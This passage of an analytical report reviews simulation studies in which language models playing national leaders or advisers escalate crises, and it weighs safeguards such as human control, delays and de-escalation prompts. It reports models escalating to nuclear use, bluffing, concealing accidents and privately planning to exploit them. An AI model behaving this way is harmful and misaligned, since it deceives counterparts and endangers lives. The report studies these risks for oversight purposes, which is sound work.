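| CSIS, Green State | The rival's AI | Whether players knew its capabilities | The effect of secrecy about a rival's system |

Only RAND's game had a strategic adviser that clearly affected the course of events, and the game's designers did not compare that adviser with one that could explain its advice.

### Invented machines and pushy organisers

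Designers of wargames with autonomous systems have to decide what machines that don't exist yet can do. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, adapted the rules of a commercial tabletop game to include robotic combat vehicles. The Atlantic Council based its game Aquatic Tiger on assumptions about what AI-controlled submarine drones would be able to do in a few years. Such assumptions are reasonable for planning, but a designer who expects AI to be erratic will write erratic behaviour into the rules, so seeing that behaviour in the game isn't evidence that real AI is erratic. The weapon in the Hoover game misfired because the misfire was scripted, so the results are evidence of how people respond to a misfire, but not of how likely one is.

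In Ba's Maze the organisers pushed for escalation, though people often suspect wargame players of escalating to make something happen. The American team resisted raising its alert level until it had no other option, and the Chinese team kept choosing conventional forces when the organisers suggested a nuclear strike. The organisers still began the last move with a Chinese nuclear torpedo that killed 5,000 American sailors. The two teams had no time to talk to each other, so no player could have telephoned the enemy. Valle and colleagues list most of these problems themselves.

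A wargame's results also depend on who plays the enemy. In the game that Keating joined, political staffers and China specialists in Washington played China's military leaders, and they may have reasoned more like Americans than like Chinese generals. This is a particular problem for studying misperception, because players from the same country, who have often read the same books, may understand each other better than real enemies would.

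Wargame designers face a more basic trade-off between control and realism. In the Taiwan game, a team's choices in the first move did not affect the situation in the second. Lamparth and colleagues could therefore compare 48 teams facing the same situation, but this design removed the consequences that make a spiral possible. RAND's players faced the consequences of their moves, but nobody can tell from one game whether a different group would have sunk the submarine.

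### A fair test of opacity

Researchers could adapt Lin-Greenberg's method. Pairs of teams would play the same crisis against each other, and every team would have an AI adviser. Half of the pairs would receive a truthful explanation with every recommendation. The recommendations would have to follow the same rules in both groups, so that only the explanations differed.

Nobody can yet extract a complete explanation from a large neural network, so the adviser would have to be a simpler program whose advice the researchers could fully explain. If even perfect explanations made no difference, better interpretability tools would be unlikely to prevent this kind of war.

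Some pairs of players should receive an explanation that is as long and sounds as sensible as the real one but leaves out the actual reason for the advice. This would help researchers tell whether players benefited from understanding the advice or only from slowing down to read. Other pairs should get the same unexplained advice from a human expert, to test whether opacity is worse when the adviser is a machine.

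The adviser should also be right some of the time, because a team that rejects every warning will never start a war by mistake but will be unprepared for a real attack. Researchers would need to count both unwanted wars and missed threats. They should let the teams telephone each other and vary the time for a decision, perhaps between the five minutes that China's leaders had in the 2018 scenario and the 28 that the Americans had. In some runs, each team could also see the other side's explanations, which would separate the effect of not understanding its own adviser from the effect of not understanding the enemy's.

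All this would take a lot of people. If 40 per cent of crises ended in war without explanations and 20 per cent with them, researchers would need about 160 crises to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With two teams in each crisis, and teams as big as those in the Taiwan game, even the simplest comparison would need more than 1,400 players. Schneider had run over a hundred wargames in five years when she launched the Hoover Institution's programme, so a study of this size might be possible. But if explanations only reduced the rate of war from 40 to 30 per cent, researchers would need about 700 crises, and there may not be enough willing national security experts to play them.

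## How do AI models behave when they play national leaders in a crisis?

Since 2024, several research groups have put language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. Most of the models escalated, and some used nuclear weapons. Researchers disagree about whether the models or the games caused this, which makes it hard to predict how a strategic AI would behave.

### The first experiments, in 2024

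Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight countries interacting over 14 days. In each simulation, one language model ran all eight countries. They compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama-2-Chat and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each simulated day, the model wrote private reasoning for each country and chose up to three actions from a list of 27, which included trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no conflict.

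The researchers scored each action from −2 for a peaceful step to 60 for a nuclear attack. Every model escalated at the start, and none had significantly lowered its average score by the end. All five kept building up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed. In some runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score jumped by more than half in one day, and the researchers found no reliable pattern that predicted the jumps.

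GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. When there was no initial conflict, GPT-3.5 used them in 0.2 per cent of its actions. The eight countries took nearly 600 actions per simulation, so this was slightly more than one nuclear attack per simulation on average. GPT-4-Base used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, and ended its reasoning for one attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

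Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 48 teams of experts who had played the same Taiwan crisis. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated a discussion among six players and then chose the team's actions. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. In the first move, all three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the AI weapon to select targets more often than the experts did.

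Even expert teams that began with calming actions chose aggressive ones in the second move about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-4 and about 85 per cent for the other two models. The experts and the models differed most clearly in their discussions. In what Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", the simulated players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions emphasised that they had to argue their way to an agreement.

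### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more detailed game with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns, with each model facing each rival six times and itself once. The two fictional states resembled the superpowers around 1960. Alpha had better technology and more nuclear weapons, while Beta had a much larger army.

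In each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced what it would do (its signal) and chose what it would actually do (its action). The two could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides chose at the same time and saw each other's signals and actions only afterwards. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side with the more aggressive action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

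Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a warning, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident was told about it.

The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 games, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Highest level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
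|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear strike or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced. Gemini's matched only half the time. GPT-5.2's matched about three-quarters of the time, and when they didn't, it more often did less than it had announced. After a nuclear action of any kind, including threats, the rival chose a milder action in the next turn only 25 per cent of the time.

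### What does the 95 per cent refer to?

The best-known figure from Payne's study is 95 per cent, or 20 of the 21 games. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) cites it as the share of games with tactical nuclear use. Payne's passage on the taboo against nuclear weapons supports that citation, although the study's overview of results gives the same figure for a milder measure, games in which both sides at least made nuclear signals. In the one game without tactical use, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

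The figure still exaggerates how readily the models attacked. Payne counts every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, but two of the six actions in that range are threats against cities, not attacks. The counts also include accidents. The rate per game also rises with the number of turns. A player who picked at random from the 30 actions would choose one of those six at least once in 91 per cent of 11-turn games.

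The models never made a concession, which is stronger evidence because random choice can't explain it. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture of restraint to surrender. A random player would have picked one of them about 170 times in the roughly 650 choices the models made. The mildest action the models chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times.

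Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have left the models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that conceding normally meant losing territory to the rival, and the rules gave no credit for avoiding a war or saving lives. A human player trying to win might also have ignored those eight actions, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

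### Deadlines and accidents

Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, at which point the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 played very differently when there was a deadline.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games with a tactical strike or higher | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action, on a scale up to 1,000 | 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between two kinds of threat to cities) |

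Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one.

Payne concludes that GPT-5.2's restraint depended on there always being another turn. This is plausible, but the games with deadlines also had more frightening scenarios. One included the line "success requires decisive nuclear action", and in another, defeat would mean the imprisonment or execution of the leaders' government. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. A deadline also makes attacking on the last turn unusually tempting, because the game ends before the victim can retaliate. In a real crisis, the enemy could still retaliate from its submarines after an ultimatum expired.

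GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war twice without choosing it. In one game it chose a final nuclear warning, one step below all-out war. In the other it chose a campaign of tactical strikes, three steps below, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned both into attacks on the enemy's capital and population centres. (Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main results clearly show it did not.) Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on the fourth turn of a game in which both sides had been told to expect a nuclear attack.

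There were 46 accidents, in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts encouraged the models to consider telling the other side about an accident, but none ever did, and their rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate aggression. Telling the rival might not have helped, since it had no way to check the claim. In a few cases, the models' private reasoning was about how to exploit the accident, for example by letting the rival think they were reckless.

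### Asking for a recommendation

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for advice instead of having them play leaders. Two experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Eight models had to recommend what a named country should do. In the escalation scenarios, they had five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and sometimes added sentences saying that its survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. They gave every prompt to every model five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

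No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. The average share also varied by country, from 31 per cent for North Korea to 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding the sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the share by 4 to 8 percentage points in three models and made no significant difference in the other five.

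The models were often inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and 24 per cent of the time they included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Gemini was the most consistent but also recommended nuclear use most often, so consistent advice isn't necessarily cautious. Some of the inconsistency came from the randomness in how models choose their words. A government could reduce this randomness to get more consistent answers, but then it might never learn how close the model had come to recommending something else.

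### Asking in Japanese

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether the language of a prompt could change a model's advice. The model advises Alpha, which is competing with Beta for a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Nine rounds have already taken place, and the model decides what Alpha does in the tenth and last. A nuclear launch destroys Beta and wins the game immediately, with no possible retaliation. According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders expect the model "to WIN". The prompt does not mention civilians or ethics.

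Touchent ran three versions, in which Alpha was losing badly, tied, or so far ahead that it would win without launching. Nine models each played every version 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives the launch rates for four of the models, in English and then in Japanese.

| Model | Alpha losing | Tied | Alpha winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, 43% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
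| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, 90% | 93%, 17% | 40%, 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 53%, 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 93% | 100%, 97% |

In some situations, the Claude models and Gemini Pro were much more restrained in Japanese than in English. Switching to Japanese made little difference to GPT-5.2 or the other models that launched almost every time in English.

In another experiment, the language the model reasoned in affected its decisions more than the language of the prompt. Touchent gave Claude Sonnet the version in which Alpha was winning and told it to write all its analysis in a particular language. With an English prompt, it launched 93 per cent of the time when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent.

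Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on their victims, and that reasoning in Japanese leads models to associate the weapons with those victims. Claude's Japanese reasoning did contain more moral language than its English reasoning, although the prompt contained none. But it hardly ever referred to history. The name Hiroshima, written in Japanese characters, appeared once in 8,646 reasoning texts from all the models.

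### Why do the models escalate?

Researchers have blamed the models themselves, their training texts and the goals set in the games. These explanations overlap, because a model's habits come partly from its training texts, but they lead to different predictions.

Different models can behave very differently in the same situation, and Payne emphasises their dispositions. In Payne's scenario about a wavering alliance, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond the mildest nuclear signal. Touchent's results show this even more clearly because every model got the same prompt. When the prompt was in English and Alpha was already winning, Claude Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did, a difference that a goal alone can't explain.

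In an essay that League and Dawson quote, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the training texts, which they say contain a great deal about coercion and deterrence and much less about calming a crisis. Rivera and colleagues suggested something similar in 2024 and said it needed testing. The Japanese results fit this explanation, and so does a series of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran. In those games, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier. It seems to have been repeating history rather than responding to the state of the game.

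Training texts can't be the whole explanation either. GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base presumably learned from much the same texts, yet GPT-4-Base regularly launched nuclear attacks and GPT-4 never did. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief about the experiment, concludes that GPT-4's later training matters a great deal. The comparison isn't perfect, because GPT-4-Base also received less information about past moves.

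League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect that AI players escalate because of the goals they are given. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they carried out some nuclear tests as demonstrations but didn't go to war. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides still found a way out of the crisis. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game escalated to nuclear use. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to have settled the question.

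The results for GPT-5.2, which appears in three of the studies, support their suspicion.

| Study | GPT-5.2's role | What it had to achieve | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Adviser to a real country | No set goal | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Leader | Keep its allies or its standing as a power | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Leader | Win before time ran out, or survive | 100% of games |
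| Touchent | Adviser to an invented country | "WIN" | 93–100% of answers |

Payne's rates are per game and the others are per answer, which explains only part of the gap. A model that used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of its turns would do so at least once in about 20 per cent of 11-turn games, not in all of them. The studies also differ in that nobody could retaliate in Touchent's game and Payne's figures include threats against cities.

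The most likely explanation is that goals and dispositions work together. A goal gives a model a reason to escalate, and the model's training affects how strong that reason has to be. Lamparth and colleagues found a small example when they compared games with and without the president's three priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. With the priorities included, GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels more often. GPT-4 became less likely to choose two of the options for holding fire, but no more likely to shoot.

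If goals turned out to be the main cause, that would not be very reassuring. A national security staff asking for strategic advice would almost certainly say what the country wanted, and "resolve the dispute on our terms" is a fairly normal goal for a government.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

League and Dawson propose to keep the model version and scenario fixed while varying whether the model sets its own goals or receives one from the game, and whether it chooses its moves from a menu or describes them freely. The menu matters because a list that includes ten nuclear actions, as Payne's did, may suggest moves that a model would not otherwise have proposed. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough. A set of 300 runs, half with an assigned goal, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 16 percentage points in how often games turned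 nuclear.

This would show how much the goals and the menu matter, but a test with one model can't separate disposition from training texts. To separate them, the researchers would need to repeat the test with several models and further train copies of a model with public weights on different texts, for example deterrence theory for one copy and histories of crises that ended peacefully for another.

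| Main cause of escalation | Remove the goal | Change the model | Change the training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's goals | Large drop | Little change | Little change |
| The model's disposition | Little change | Large change | Little change if later training stays the same |
| The training texts | Little change | Little change if the models learned from similar texts | Large change |

If a goal made one model escalate and left another calm, both causes would be at work. That is what the existing studies suggest.

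### Sudden jumps, wording and stated reasons

A system can be unpredictable without being opaque. A program that rolled dice to choose between peace and war would be unpredictable, but anyone could understand it. So the mixed answers that Jensen and colleagues found don't prove that the models are opaque, and a government could discover them by asking the same question several times.

The jumps in Payne's games are more troubling because they followed long periods of consistent behaviour. The models usually predicted each other well. Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the rival's actual move 66 per cent of the time, on a scale from −95 to 1,000. But in one game, Claude was close to total victory on the 11th of 12 turns when it took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that its rival's "resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy cities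 and won. Price and colleagues feared that states would misjudge a rival's system because they had never seen it, but Claude misjudged its rival despite having seen its recent moves, because those moves came from a different stage of the crisis.

Sensitivity to wording is a better sign of opacity. Adding Touchent's instruction to reason in English to a prompt already written in English raised Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent in a game that Alpha was already winning. Nobody reading the two prompts would have guessed this, and the result doesn't show which other harmless-looking sentences might have a similar effect. A staff officer who tidied up the instructions for a strategic AI could change its advice without realising it.

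The models' stated reasons only partly matched their moves. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often wrote that its restraint was failing but remained restrained. In one turn, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation and also threatened to destroy cities. In one of Touchent's English runs where Alpha was losing, Claude Sonnet launched after calling the decision "moral, not strategic".

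Payne made each model write its assessment before choosing an action, which rules out an excuse invented afterwards but doesn't show that the assessment caused the action. A direct test would be to edit the reasoning and see whether the action changes. Touchent's experiment comes closest, since changing the language of the reasoning changed the decision. Lamparth and colleagues also found that models chose differently after writing a longer discussion. The written reasoning therefore probably has some influence, even when it leaves out the deciding factor.

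Payne's models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning, roughly three times as much as the recorded discussions of Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban missile crisis. Researchers can read all of it and still disagree about why the models escalated. Investigators after a real war probably wouldn't have such complete records, and even if they did, they might still disagree about why an AI model had escalated.

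### Playing a president and advising one

These games test only part of what a strategic AI would do. Its hardest task would be to work out what is happening from thousands of reports, some of them false or repeated. The games mostly skip this step by giving the model a short, clear description of the crisis. In the 2018 scenario, AMAS recommends war because it misinterprets a show of force. A model could show perfect restraint in Payne's game and still make that kind of mistake. The chatbot in the case of the Chinese ship also got a fact wrong, though it didn't recommend anything.

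A model told to play a president is also given a character to play. Payne's briefing described Beta's leader as unpredictable, dramatic and tolerant of risk, so Gemini was partly repeating the briefing when it wrote that its "reputation for unpredictability is a tool". Payne points out that the models kept their distinctive styles whichever country they led, so the assigned character can't fully explain their behavior. Still, a government would be unlikely to tell its own adviser to be unpredictable and take risks.

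Players also have to choose an action, whereas advisers can suggest several possibilities or ask for more information. In a small follow-up test, Jensen and colleagues allowed models to reject all the listed options, and the models did so in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Across the whole follow-up, models that rejected the list tended to combine options or add conditions, such as diplomacy with a threat in reserve.

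Most importantly, a president can refuse the advice, but none of these experiments included a human leader who could object. The model's choice was either final or only recorded. An adviser that recommends a nuclear strike once in 50 crises could be catastrophic if the president never asks for a second opinion, but might do no harm if the president always does. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues thought models were more likely to advise leaders than to replace them, but warned that leaders might come to follow the advice with little thought.

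Results from Lamparth and colleagues suggest that having a second model play the president would not have solved this problem with the models of 2024. The researchers described all the players on some simulated teams as strict pacifists and all the players on others as aggressive sociopaths, and found no significant difference in what the teams did.

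## Which safeguards could prevent such a war?

Price and colleagues propose ways to make strategic AI safer. They do not want the United States to give it up, because they think rivals and private companies will develop it whatever Washington does. They would extend the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons to strategic systems, forbid machines to recommend strategic attack, require an interrogation capability, build in delays and reminders to contact the adversary, and let countries inspect each other's military AI. Each proposal gets only a few sentences, so a government that adopted the proposals would have to work out most of the details.

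### Rules for launching and rules for advising

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. If it also covered strategic AI, it could slow the race to field systems early, which is the first step toward war. EARS, the American system in the 2018 scenario, entered service before its testing was finished. Under the expanded directive, it would have needed approval first. Price and colleagues also want the directive to cover autonomous cyber systems that cause physical effects, and to give guidance on systems that might interact with other autonomous systems.

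The Pentagon rewrote the directive in January 2023, but it still applies to weapons and exempts cyber capabilities. It normally does not cover systems that only give advice. The review that the White House ordered in 2026 could change this, and the United States would not need any other country's agreement. The best objection to extending the directive is that it lets the deputy defence secretary waive its reviews when there is an urgent military need. The leaders in the 2018 scenario demanded EARS because they felt threatened, and an official would sign a waiver under the same conditions.

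Most other rules concern nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House. A month later, Congress made it US policy, in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution calling on nuclear-armed states to maintain human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that contain AI. The United States and Russia voted against it.

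Donald Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026, at least by the American account. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would also cover conventional attacks, such as the Chinese missile strike in the 2018 scenario. But neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to Udinmwen (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). On the day they met, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin also promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration does not mention AI (full text in Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026).

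Rules on who launches a weapon do not cover who advises that person. The leaders in the 2018 scenario could have obeyed the Lima statement, the American law and the Shenzhen agreement and still fought their war, because people approved every attack. In the conference slides *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) asks whether "in the loop" refers only to the launch decision or also to assessing warnings and making recommendations. One slide reads: "What if POTUS is being informed only by screens driven by GPT?"

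Two American documents come closer to covering advice. One is the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which was still current in November 2026 according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026). It commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. "Informing" should include intelligence and advice, but an analyst who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report could satisfy that commitment. The other is a political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. It commits them to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. This applies to AI systems that give advice as well as to weapons, but the declaration is voluntary, and China and Russia have not joined.

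### Could a machine keep quiet about attacking?

Price and colleagues suggest that international rules might forbid "any recommendation for strategic attack" by an AI. The system could still describe the crisis and recommend a telephone call or a higher alert. In the 2018 scenario, this rule would have removed the Chinese system's advice to attack American bases and the American system's advice to use nuclear weapons, but it would not have prevented the American show of force. No public law or treaty contains such a ban, although a government could impose one on its own system without having to trust any other government.

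However, a warning can work like a recommendation. If a system reports an 80 per cent chance of attack by dawn and predicts that half the air force will be destroyed on the ground, the leader can infer what to do without being told.

Slovic and Lin (2026) make a broader version of this argument in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*. They say AI can help cause a nuclear war without recommending a strike, because it can amplify weaknesses in human judgement. It can overwhelm leaders with reports, some false and some accurate but misleading without context. Leaders may also suffer from "psychic numbing", in which their feelings fail to keep up with the number of victims. An immediate goal, such as saving their own troops, can crowd out consequences that are harder to picture, such as ruined harvests around the world.

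Their main evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants imagined a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and could choose to end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Support for the strike was 31.6 per cent among participants told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and only four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent, among those told it would kill 2 million.

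When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent. But the share who chose one of the two nuclear strikes rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

This experiment did not involve AI, and its participants were not leaders, so it can't show how much AI would worsen these errors. But it reveals a gap in the proposed ban. A system could list a "limited" nuclear strike next to a much larger one without recommending either, and the list might still make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons. A stricter rule could stop the system from listing nuclear options unless the president asked for them. Human staff could still provide the same list, and Slovic and Lin report that the Pentagon is already looking for more nuclear options to offer the president.

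### Explanations can make bad advice more convincing

The ability to interrogate the AI is the only proposed safeguard aimed directly at its opacity. It could most easily interrupt the events leading to war when a leader is about to act on weak evidence, as the Americans were before their show of force. It would also help investigators after a war.

Price and colleagues hope that countries might agree on a minimum standard, but they have not done so yet. Directive 3000.09 requires that trained operators can readily understand an autonomous weapon's controls, which is much easier to achieve than explaining why a neural network predicts a war. A realistic rule might only require staff to keep the records they would need to run the system again.

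A commander might have no time for an explanation, but a more worrying objection is that explanations may increase trust without improving judgement. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI. People were more likely to accept the AI's answers when it explained them, whether the answers were right or wrong.

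Suppose a strategic AI gives good advice in 80 crises and bad advice in 20. Without explanations, a leader follows 70 per cent of each kind, which is 56 pieces of good advice and 14 of bad. If explanations make all the advice sound more convincing, the leader might follow 90 per cent of each kind, which is 72 pieces of good advice and 18 of bad. The explanations seem to be a success because the leader follows more good advice, but the leader also makes four more mistakes. If one of those mistakes starts a nuclear war, the explanations have done far more harm than good.

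A government should test whether explanations help its leaders reject bad advice, rather than whether leaders like having them. A list of the three reports that most affected the advice might work better than a fluent argument, because staff can check the reports. Such a list would still not solve the problem Slovic and Lin describe, which is that a leader can understand a casualty estimate and not feel the difference between 100,000 deaths and 2 million.

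### When is a delay worth the risk?

Price and colleagues also propose communication protocols that automatically delay each step of an escalation, so that fear doesn't lead to hasty action. A system might, for example, have to wait an hour between recommending a higher alert and recommending anything more aggressive. In the 2018 scenario, Chinese leaders had only five minutes to interpret the American show of force. An hour might have been enough to discover that it was a response to their own preparations.

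The obvious objection is that the enemy may attack during the hour. The risk depends on how soon an attack could come. In the earlier example, the country without survivable forces loses 60 points if it strikes first and 100 if the enemy does. If its system reports an 80 per cent chance of attack, which is above the 60 per cent threshold, striking now looks better than waiting indefinitely.

A one-hour pause can still be the better choice. Suppose that an attack, if one is coming, has a 10 per cent chance of arriving within the hour. The pause then loses the country 3.2 points on average (0.8 × 0.1 × 40), because being struck first is 40 points worse than striking first. Suppose also that the staff have a 50 per cent chance of recognising a false alarm during the hour. The pause then gains the country 6 points on average (0.2 × 0.5 × 60) by avoiding an unnecessary war. But if a real attack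 were certain to arrive within the hour, the average loss from pausing would rise to 32 points, and the country would do better not to wait.

Delays are therefore most useful early in a crisis, before either side has missiles ready to fire. A government could build delays into its own system without a treaty, but it could also switch them off. The exchange imposed a pause on traders in 2010, but no outside authority could impose one on both sides in a crisis. An agreement to pause would be a weak defence, because frightened leaders could ignore it as easily as a built-in delay.

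### Fifty words that calmed a model

The 2018 authors also thought that programmers might build "de-escalatory parameters" into strategic AI. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) is the best test of this idea. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, in which one language model runs eight countries for 14 days. They used the version that starts without a conflict and ran it with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training.

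The researchers first changed the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses its words. They then restored the original temperature and tried adding about 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word instructions. One addition summarised a RAND review of research on escalation. Another told the model to think about how to balance its goals against the risk of an unwanted response, and a third told it to think about ways to de-escalate. They ran each version ten times.

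| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Think about balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The instruction to think about de-escalation also reduced violent actions by more than 80 per cent. The model used nuclear weapons about six times across the ten simulations without the instruction, and never with it. Telling the model what experts know about escalation helped much less.

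Elbaum and Panter go too far in concluding that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model and, as they acknowledge, did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A system that always recommended calm would score very well but be useless when an enemy was about to attack. Escalation also continued under every version, though more slowly. On the last day, the average score was 6.5 with the de-escalation instruction and 11.1 without it.

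All eight countries also received the same instruction, so the experiment shows what might happen if every government gave its system that instruction, not if only one did. And since 50 words can make a model much more peaceful, a different instruction of that length might have the opposite effect. The instructions are still worth using because they take almost no effort to add. But a government would have to test them on its own system and make sure nobody deleted them in a crisis, when an instruction such as "resolve the dispute on our terms" might seem more urgent.

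### Picking up the telephone

A system could also remind its users to contact the adversary whenever it recommends a higher alert. Price and colleagues joke that this will probably take more than a flashing banner about the "red line". Contact could keep each side from misreading the other.

Governments have made more progress on crisis communication than on the other proposals. In May 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After a summit in Washington that September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces, although Wu (2026), in *China and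 the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, notes that the Chinese statement gave few details.

One model for the incident channel is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. Its American and Russian offices exchange short messages in a standard format, day and night, mostly about arms control agreements. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks a similar channel could help rivals clarify what happened in an AI incident. Agreeing on the format would also force both governments to decide in advance what counts as an incident and who should report it.

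Al-Sayed sees a problem with copying the nuclear model because governments own their missiles, while private companies build the most advanced AI. Some recent hacking incidents became known only because companies reported them. Even a government that owned its strategic AI might not know what the AI had done. In the 2018 scenario, Chinese officials could have explained that a machine had started their military preparations only if they had noticed this themselves.

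A hotline works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even if the other side answers, it may doubt a caller who says that its government's preparations are automatic and harmless, because a government planning a surprise attack would say the same. Fearon's theory suggests that the message would be more believable if the caller's government also did something an attacker would avoid, such as ordering its missile vehicles back to base.

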